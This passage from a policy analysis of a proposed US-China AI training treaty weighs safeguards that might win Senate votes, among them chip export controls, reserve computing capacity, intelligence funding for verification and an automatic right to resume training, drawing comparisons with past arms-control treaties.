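The calculation also assumes that the agreement preserves the American lead. A common ceiling at today's American level would let China legally catch up in about eight months. Such a ceiling could meet Henry Jackson's old demand that a treaty not leave the United States inferior, but it would not satisfy a senator who wants the United States to stay ahead. Hawks would prefer a freeze that kept each country where it was, but McGuire considers China "extremely unlikely" to accept limits on its ability to catch up.

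### Safeguards that might win votes

Senators have not begun to bargain over safeguards for an AI treaty, so the safeguards' likely effect has to be inferred from earlier treaties. Tighter export controls would probably win the most Republican votes, since hawks already want them. *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) lists Cotton and two Democrats, Elizabeth Warren and Jeanne Shaheen, among the sponsors of that bill, which covers chip exports. In September, Republicans agreed to put Cotton's tracking bill and another on chipmaking equipment into the annual defence bill.

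This safeguard has two weaknesses. First, if Congress has already tightened the controls, a president cannot offer them again in return for votes, much as Clinton's four-year-old safeguards won over few senators in 1999. Second, China wants looser controls, so it might well refuse an AI agreement that came with a tighter chip embargo. Russia, by contrast, had little reason to reject New START over repairs to American weapons factories.

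Reserve computing capacity would help the United States respond to cheating. The government could keep a large cluster ready to train a new model and use it for permitted work in the meantime. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, 100,000 H100s would cost roughly $3 billion, far less than the $85 billion promised for nuclear weapons facilities during the New START debate. Buildings, power and replacement chips would add to the cost. China would probably build a reserve too, which would make a rapid breakout easier for both countries.

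More intelligence funding would address verification most directly, as David Boren's satellites did in 1988. Intelligence agencies could use it to trace chip sales, recruit sources in Chinese companies and develop sensors for data centres. The Senate could also require the president to certify each year that monitoring was good enough. This would probably appeal to senators who were undecided about verification, but not to those who opposed the limits themselves.

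An automatic right to resume training would address the hawks' complaint that presidents discover violations and then do nothing. The Senate could require American limits to lapse if China refuses an inspection or the president cannot certify compliance. China would have to agree to this in the treaty, or the United States might violate it by resuming training.

The trigger would have to be hard to set off by mistake. If inspectors made 20 visits a year and each had a 2 per cent chance of producing a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 33 per cent in a year and 70 per cent within three years. The Reagan administration's charge that the Soviet Union had probably tested bombs above 150 kilotons shows how a government can mistakenly allege a violation. A refusal to admit inspectors would be a safer trigger because there would be little doubt that it had happened. But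 a right to resume has a serious drawback for a senator who fears losing control of AI, because American companies would answer a dangerous Chinese project by starting one of their own.
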